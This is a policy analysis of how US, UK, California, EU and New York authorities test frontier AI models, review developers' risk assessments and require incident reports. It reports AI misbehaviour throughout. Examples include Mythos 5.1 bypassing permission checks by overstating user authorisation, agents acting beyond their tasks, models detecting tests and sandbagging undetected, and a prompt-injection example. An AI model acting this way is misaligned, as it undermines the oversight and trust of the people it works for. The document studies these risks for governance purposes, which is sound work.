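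By late September the US government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until American officials had checked them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

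A request to go first can affect whether British testers get a model before the developer's partners do. If American officials use all 30 days and the developer sends the model to its partners the next day, British testers who have to wait would get it at the same time as the partners, or later.

Washington withdrew the request less than three weeks after making it, according to an 11 October Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access. Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported that Narayan told Bloomberg a country that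 relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5.2.

The US and UK governments both lose something if only one of them tests a model. In 2024 the US institute used 40 publicly available hacking challenges, so a model's training data might have included solutions to some of them. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which were private. UK AISI also has more money than the US institute and can draw on Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its defence scientists, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The American testers can get help from the NSA.

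That August, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its work only at the end of September, after tightening internet controls and starting to monitor tests as they ran, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So for much of September, it could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 even with full access. The realistic conditions that governments need for testing hacking ability also make the tests risky.

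### Whether the American tests are really voluntary

Section 3 of the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray nonetheless sees "mandatory implications" in the voluntary framework (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026), and Breaking Defense wrote that there was "no opting-out" of the NSA's oversight.

The second claim overstates what the order says. The NSA must build a benchmark, and nothing stops it from testing models already on sale. But the order does not require developers to hand over unreleased models, and it sets no penalty for refusing.

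The better argument is that the federal government has leverage over developers. It buys AI, controls exports of the chips that run it and can investigate the companies that make it. Under the framework, it also helps decide which banks, hospitals and utilities get a covered model first, and any developer would like to have those customers. A developer may therefore find it hard to refuse a request that isn't legally binding. September's request to hold models back from Britain had no stated legal force either, yet when Washington withdrew it, the news was that developers could now share models with UK AISI without "running afoul" of the administration.

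Defenders of the framework can reply that companies also influence the government. Technology executives objected to the May draft, and the president replaced it with a weaker one. A company that thinks the process is too slow can still release its model, and the government would need some other legal power to stop it. The ban on licensing also makes it harder for officials to turn 30 days of access into a power to block releases.

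Testing is voluntary in law but probably hard to refuse for an American company with a very capable model. Britain's experience supports this, since UK AISI asked for the same kind of access without comparable leverage and Anthropic was able to exclude it. The ban on licensing only prevents officials from using section 3 to create a licence. It would not bind Congress, and a later order could replace it. Informal pressure also leaves developers without the fixed criteria, deadlines and appeals that a law could provide. The US position on British testing changed twice in about a month without any change in the law.

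### CAISSI's independence

Officials have been moving control of the American tests closer to the president. In the spring of 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information.

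In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a small and unsettled organisation. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

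Critics told AP that the White House might change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It could also help coordinate the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, which are already involved in the framework, and settle disagreements between them.

Both effects are plausible, though there is no evidence that anyone has altered a result. The end of publication is the more serious change, because it removes the easiest way to check whether anyone has. When the institutes published their methods and scores in 2024, researchers could compare the American and British results and ask about the differences. If the centre's findings now go only to the White House and the developer, both of which may want the release to go smoothly, outsiders have to trust that an alarming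 result would lead to action.

### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, a newer problem that even an independent tester with plenty of time would face. In its own pre-release tests, UK AISI found that in 96% of cases Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

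A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts tests of ability less than tests of behavior. If a model breaks into a practice computer, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspected a test. However, a model might fail on purpose to look harmless, which is one more reason to treat scores as minimum estimates of ability.

The problem is worse in tests of behaviour, because a model may behave well only because it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of tasks it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. In 200 real tasks, it would misbehave about ten times. If it suspects a test in 96% of the testers' tasks, it would misbehave in only 0.2% of them, and there is about a two-in-three chance that 200 test tasks would reveal no misbehaviour.

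The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, because it measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it was convinced of it or acted on it. A model might have the same suspicion during ordinary work, in which case its behaviour in tests could be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Testers would have to compare the two to find out, but a government with a few weeks of access to an unreleased model has no ordinary work to compare with the tests.

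Testers can make their simulations more convincing, for example by removing inconsistencies in the data and tool responses that reveal a test. They can also check whether the reasoning text a model writes before it acts mentions a test, but this works only as long as that text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. The developer has better evidence from monitoring the model outside tests. OpenAI does this during training and while its staff use its models, when the work is real and the model has less reason to suspect a test. Government testers see this evidence only if the company records it and sends it to them.

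## Risk assessments that developers write and submit

Government testers have at most a few weeks with a new model, while the developer has months, so officials get much of what they know about a model's dangers from the developer's own risk assessment. California and the European Union now require these assessments for the most capable models. An assessment starts with a way people could come to serious harm and ends with the developer's reasons for releasing the model despite that risk.

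### What an assessment contains

A full assessment has six parts:

1. The threat scenario describes who might do what with the model, or what the model might do by itself.
2. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the scenario becomes a serious concern.
3. The test method is how the developer measured that ability.
4. The result is the score, or the opinion of the experts who tried the model.
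5. The safeguards are the measures that should prevent the harm, such as filters on the model's answers.
6. The remaining risk is the danger that the developer thinks is left with the safeguards in place, and its reasons for accepting it.

Developers set their own risk thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches tier 2 when it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches tier 3 when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. For tier 2, OpenAI compares the model's help with what people could do using 2021 tools, so the threshold doesn't rise as capable chatbots become common.

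California's SB 53 specifies only the scale and type of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't cover the risk that a model will harm thousands of people one at a time, so the law doesn't require developers to assess it.

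### From a score to a release

Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 alongside the models on 1 September. It is more than 200 pages long. The two models have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 is the public version and Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. The card's assessment of biological weapons shows how a developer gets from a test score to a decision.

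A model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a known biological or chemical weapon.

Anthropic used three automated tests for this threshold. The first had two long tasks in which the model had to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus from start to finish. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. On the second, which tested virology knowledge and included images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did much worse on the third, which involved designing DNA fragments that would get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. It met all five criteria for one of ten viruses, and Anthropic's lower level of concern starts at ten out of ten.

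Specialists also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated how useful it was from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and treated it as if it did. It lists the resulting protections: filters that check conversations as they happen, controls on who is exempt from the filters, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. With these in place, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be "low, but still not negligible", and released the model.

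The scores had little influence on this decision. Anthropic had already treated earlier, weaker models as having crossed CB-1, so it would almost certainly have applied the same protections if the model had scored 0.79 instead of 0.81. The card's conclusion that the remaining risk is low depends on how well the protections work. The card refers readers to a separate risk report from August for the reasons, and the public version of that report has redactions.

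Scores mattered even less for the higher threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. The model beat Anthropic's benchmarks on both automated tests for CB-2. In one, which involved designing RNA sequences, it did better than three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had taken the same test. Anthropic also had five teams of biologists and AI experts use the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those without, and Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of specialist knowledge.

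Anthropic nonetheless decided that the model does not cross CB-2, because reviewers found that it rarely had original ideas, went along with weak plans and made errors that only an expert would catch. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the opinions of a few people, who did not always agree. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a zero.

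### What an official could check

A Cal OES official who had only the system card could confirm that the scores exceed the stated benchmarks and that Anthropic applied the safeguards its policy requires for CB-1. The official could also compare the virology knowledge score with the one in the previous card. It was 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, so that ability had not grown. The crop-disease exercise seems to point towards CB-2, and the official could ask Anthropic why it gave the exercise less weight than the reviewers' criticisms.

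The official could not rerun the tests. Several scores come from an earlier version of the model without its usual safeguards, because the normal version often refuses to answer questions about dangerous viruses. Outsiders can't use that earlier version, and it too sometimes refused or underperformed. The official also could not tell from a list of protections how often a determined attacker gets past them. A government testing institute with access to the model could investigate some of this, but UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

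Verbal ratings such as "low" also cause trouble. The summary of the Mythos 5 card at first rated the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low", the rating in the body of the card. For Mythos 5.1 it raised the rating to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. In the Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic gives the previous rating as "very low". An official who had kept the uncorrected Mythos 5 summary would see "low" in it, and would need to know about the correction to understand the change.

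### The rules in California, the EU, New York and Illinois

California has separate rules for models a company releases and models it uses internally. The EU requires developers to send the regulator a fuller report.

| Document | Who receives it | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (SB 53) | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | For large developers: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the developer's own framework |
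| Internal-use summary (SB 53) | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally |
| Safety and Security Model Report (EU Code of Practice) | EU AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with later updates | The risk assessment, the safeguards and the justification for accepting the remaining risk |

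Under California law, a developer must publish its transparency report but doesn't have to send it to the state. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and languages. A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or the public. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

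Under SB 53, a developer releases a model when it gives the model to any outsider to use, unless that outsider mainly helps to develop or test it. A developer therefore can't avoid the report by limiting a model to selected customers. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, but still published a full system card.

The EU's Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories can send the Model Report up to 15 working days late if they act in good faith and provide an interim version. According to OpenAI's framework, the company records the conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk might no longer hold. It promises to update the report if it has reason to believe the justification no longer holds, for example because further training has changed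 what the model can do or a serious incident has occurred.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI releases models often enough that it could use the last exception frequently, even though customers may keep using the older model.

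The New York and Illinois laws also require developers to publish safety protocols that include risk assessments, according to KPMG, and Illinois has added further requirements. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet some of their duties by following federal standards that are substantially equivalent. If Congress or a federal agency adopted a weak standard, whether developers could use it to meet those duties would depend on how strictly the states interpreted "substantially equivalent".

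A developer can write one assessment for several governments. OpenAI treats the EU Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, and Anthropic has a single compliance framework for both jurisdictions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

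### Models that companies use before release

Developers use new models for their own coding and research, sometimes for months, before selling them. Anthropic's researchers and engineers used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before September. One of the company's threat scenarios concerns a model that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets. A model used on a developer's internal systems fits this description well, since those systems hold the code and weights of future models.

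During this internal use, Anthropic's monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other AI agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. At just under that rate, ten million outputs would include almost 1,000 cases.

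Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly came to believe that the model might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company then encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used software tools, initially restricted internal access, and paused work that did not yet meet the new rules. The public could read about these precautions on 3 September, the day OpenAI released the model.

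*OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI dropped the release of a newer Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task. This is good evidence that assessments can change release decisions. But because OpenAI did not release the model, it owed no transparency report. If its staff kept using the model, the confidential summary to Cal OES would be California's only routine way to learn about the risk.

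That summary is the weakest document in the table. Developers submit it through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, which also takes incident reports. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports but does not require it to do anything with the summaries. The law does not specify what a summary must contain. It covers "any assessment" of internal use, but lets developers set how often they make assessments in their own frameworks.

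Three months is also a long time in AI development. Suppose a developer submits a summary on 31 March, starts using a much stronger model on 1 April and releases it on 1 June. The next summary is due at the end of June, so the public will read about the model's risks before Cal OES gets the confidential summary.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries. A previous set of amendments would also have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold, according to another Assembly analysis. Under the final law, developers submit summaries of assessments and results, which gives them more room to decide what to mention.

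### The complaint about GPT-6 Astra

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. On 14 September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

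The framework commits OpenAI to assessing models for the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The Midas Project found no risk tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead rated GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The lack of a loss-of-control rating was awkward because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

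OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the law.

The framework's wording partly supports OpenAI, because the company does not plainly promise there to publish a tier for every model in the system card. OpenAI says that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that its approach to manipulation and most of its loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory. But it also says that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk, and SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary, and if it made no such assessment, it appears to have skipped a step in its own process.

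OpenAI could also argue that the system card covers the subject under other headings. The card reports that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from monitors and could sometimes evade them when told to carry out sabotage. These findings resemble the framework's description of tier 2, a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. But without a published rating, officials can't tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra has reached that tier. The EU's AI Office may know more if OpenAI included the tiers in its Model Report, but that report is private and would not satisfy California's duty to publish.

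The Midas Project had made a similar complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI replied that its policy required extra safeguards only for models that combined high hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the policy's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

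Neither complaint is a legal finding, but both show a problem with holding companies to rules they write themselves. A developer that publishes exact thresholds takes on more legal risk than a competitor that promises to use good judgement, because a vague promise is harder to break.

It also took an outside group to spot the missing tiers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned of this before the law took effect. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

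### How informative system cards are

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depended on private test methods, very large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public could not use. The problem was common across the industry, and Anthropic gave more information than the other two companies on some subjects.

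The researchers were more critical of how the card presented bad news. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported this, but under a reassuring headline. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 had similar problems. An official who reads only the opening summary may therefore miss the most important findings, even when the developer has disclosed them.

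Developers also revise cards after release. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its section on the limits of its alignment tests to explain that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable. The company disclosed the change in a log, but people who decided in the first week whether to rely on the model had read a more reassuring version.

### Thin summaries and secret details

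Critics say that summaries leave out the information a government would need to judge them. A statement that a developer tested a model, found the risk low and applied appropriate safeguards could describe almost any release. According to ARI, Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, said that the law "does a little, not enough".

Developers reply that detailed reports can help attackers and competitors. A full account of the virology tests might show an attacker where the model is most useful, and a list of the jailbreaks that still work would show how to get past its safeguards. Competitors could learn from measurements of how much a model speeds up a company's research, and Anthropic removed such measurements from its public risk report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues for starting with transparency for a different reason, which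 is that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The risk of leaks is a weaker reason to withhold detail from the government than from the public. California receives only summaries of internal-use assessments, even though they are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The EU asks for the full assessment, which is better as long as the recipient can protect it.

A developer could report many useful details without helping anyone build a weapon. It could state which version of the model it tested, how many experts took part and how much they disagreed, how often the safeguards failed in testing, and what result would have changed its decision. This would fit on a page or two. For Mythos 5.1, an official would learn more about the remaining risk from the failure rate of the biological filters than from a more precise virology score.

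Even with more detail, reports from different companies would not be comparable. In an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that comparable reports depend on test methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's tier 2 describe nearly the same danger, but the companies can use different tests and different pass marks. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Scott Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to get better at evaluating models if it wants to verify what developers report.

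Support for requiring more than self-written reports has grown since SB 53 took effect. In August 2026, OpenAI said that California's rules should do more than require reporting (Fortune, 2026). On 18 November, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Baseline standards would address the weakness behind the Astra complaint, which is that a developer can lower its legal risk by promising less.

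## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

Incident reports inform officials of what a model has done, while risk assessments cover what its developer expects it to do. The laws that require incident reports define "incident" much more narrowly than people do in everyday use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

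### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 has required incident reports since 1 January 2026. The duty falls on every company that has started training a frontier model, whatever its revenue. The California Legislature listed four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
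2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

Under the injury requirement for breaches, if criminals copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to file an incident report until someone was hurt as a result, and by then it would be far too late to get the weights back.

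Catastrophic risk means the same here as in the risk assessments. It is the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades control.

These conditions exclude some very large events. If an unsupervised agent stole $900 million from a bank, the theft would fall below the threshold. If it stole $400 million from each of three banks, the total would be $1.2 billion, and the developer's duty to report would depend on whether the thefts were a "single incident". The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer whose model had guided a poisoner through a published recipe could therefore argue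 that it didn't have to report the incident, even if 60 people died.

A developer's report can be useful even after a catastrophe that kills dozens of people. The government would already know about the deaths, but it might not know that an AI model was involved, and the developer may hold the only records that prove it.

Loss of control has a much lower threshold for harm. One injury is enough, even a minor one. If a frontier model running a warehouse robot escaped its operator's control and the robot broke a worker's wrist, the developer would probably have to report it. The developer probably wouldn't have to report a loss of control that destroyed $900 million worth of data but injured no one, unless the model had also deceived the developer. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so developers have to decide whether a robot that ignores one command has escaped control or merely malfunctioned.

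Deception is the only one of the four that requires no harm, which makes it the closest thing in California law to a duty to report near misses. But the definition is narrow. The model has to deceive its developer, so lying to a website or another company isn't enough. The deception also has to be aimed at controls or monitoring and demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1 produced a borderline case. The model sometimes got past permission checks by overstating what a user had authorised. This happened during real work, a permission check is a control, and overstating one's authority is arguably deceptive. But the model was trying to finish ordinary tasks, and Anthropic could reasonably say that a few such cases did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer makes that judgement first, and Cal OES never hears about the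 event if the developer decides that the risk did not materially increase.

### California's deadlines and form

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must within 24 hours tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority need not be Cal OES.

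Read literally, the 24-hour rule misses some imminent threats. It applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses the imminent risk, and most types of critical safety incident require someone to have been hurt already. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the developer learns that they plan to use the model to attack a water system the next day. Nobody has been injured, so the theft isn't yet a critical safety incident and the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. Any reasonable company would call the police anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to.

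The law requires the reporting form to cover four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

This list is a minimum, and Cal OES can ask for more. It is short enough for a company to complete while its engineers are still investigating. The company may amend its report when it learns more but doesn't have to, so the state's only record of an incident could be an account written in the first two weeks.

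Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. From 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state attorney general has to seek in court. Public embarrassment would probably do more harm than the fine to a company with revenue in the tens of billions.

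### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 defined an incident more broadly than California's law does. It included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, and a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. The amended Act drops most of the differences and follows California's wording much more closely.

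New York's law kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, 72 hours instead of 15 days. Developers report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and already requires them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

If a developer discovers an incident at noon on 4 January 2027, its report to New York is due by noon on 7 January and its report to California by 19 January. Three days is rarely long enough to work out why an AI agent did something, so in their first reports to New York, developers will mostly say that something happened and that they are looking into it. These reports are still useful to officials who may need to warn others.

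When the 72-hour reporting period starts may matter more than its length. The governor's office described it as starting when a developer determines that an incident occurred. If the new office interprets the law that way, a company could spend several weeks deciding whether an event qualified and still report it on time.

Illinois has also passed a law similar to California's. A developer that operates in all three states will find it simplest to work to the shortest deadline and the broadest definition, so that its engineers don't have to check three sets of rules during an incident. Developers may therefore follow the strictest state's rules in the other states too, as long as those rules differ enough to matter.

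### The European Union's graded deadlines

The EU requires reports of much smaller harms. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

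In the EU, one death is enough to require a report, even if the model caused it only indirectly. A developer could therefore have to report a case in which its chatbot encouraged a single user's suicide. California would require a report only if the case also fitted one of its four categories.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. They must also tell national authorities where appropriate. The Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into dates for the companies that sign it:

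| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Suspecting that the model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm is enough, so the developer can't wait for proof.

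The Code gives developers longer to report a death than a data breach, probably because its deadlines depend partly on how much a fast warning would help. An attack on one power grid may spread to the next, and other operators can protect themselves if someone warns them on the second day. A fast warning cannot undo a death, and working out whether a model's advice contributed to it may involve doctors, relatives and months of conversation records.

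After the first report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, if a developer learns on 1 March that its model helped disable part of a power grid, its first report is due on 3 March. If it files that day, updates are due by 31 March and 28 April. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July. Over these four months, the AI Office receives an account of the events, the harm, the evidence of the model's role, the developer's response and its analysis of the cause, while California might have only the short form from the first two weeks.

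The Code doesn't require developers to report near misses separately. But when a developer reports a serious incident, it should include related patterns from its monitoring, which can contain data on near misses. The AI Office therefore learns about earlier warning signs only after real harm has occurred.

A developer that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey Article 55, but it has no agreed timetable to cite if the Commission thinks it reported too slowly. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market. No US office that receives incident reports has comparable powers over a model.

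### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October 2026, the White House told AI companies that they too had to report incidents to the federal government. The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

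*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the task force's full statement. The task force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It said the process was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

The statement is worded like a legal order, but it cites no statute, sets no penalty for failing to report, and doesn't define an incident or what "immediately" means. Read literally, it would require a company to tell the White House every time a chatbot's bad advice caused a problem. The 2023 federal reporting system rested on the Defense Production Act, but the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

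The task force also referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. President Trump has called the accord he and AI executives signed in September "morally binding", which strongly suggests that it isn't legally binding.

Companies have practical reasons to comply anyway. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary and one of the task force's leaders, has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat may well persuade a company to report a dramatic event, but it is less helpful to an engineer deciding whether an odd log entry must be reported.

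At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Michael to turn the demand into a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, in which the task force is to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

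On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in September that the classified-benchmark framework under Executive Order 14409 had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released.

### Control incidents and near misses

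The best federal definitions come from a separate document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published the day after the task force's meeting. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. The ninth is "Notify Government".

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but must be intended to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed or notices it.

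A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble. The two can overlap, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. Some hypothetical cases show where the boundaries lie:

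| Event | How the definitions apply |
|---|---|
| An agent that should work only on a practice website submits a form on the real one | Control incident, if the action is significant |
| An agent makes a payment from a company account that nobody authorised | Control incident, though possibly not a cybersecurity incident |
| Hidden text on a web page tells an agent to email out a customer list, and it does | Cybersecurity incident; an adversary gave the instruction |
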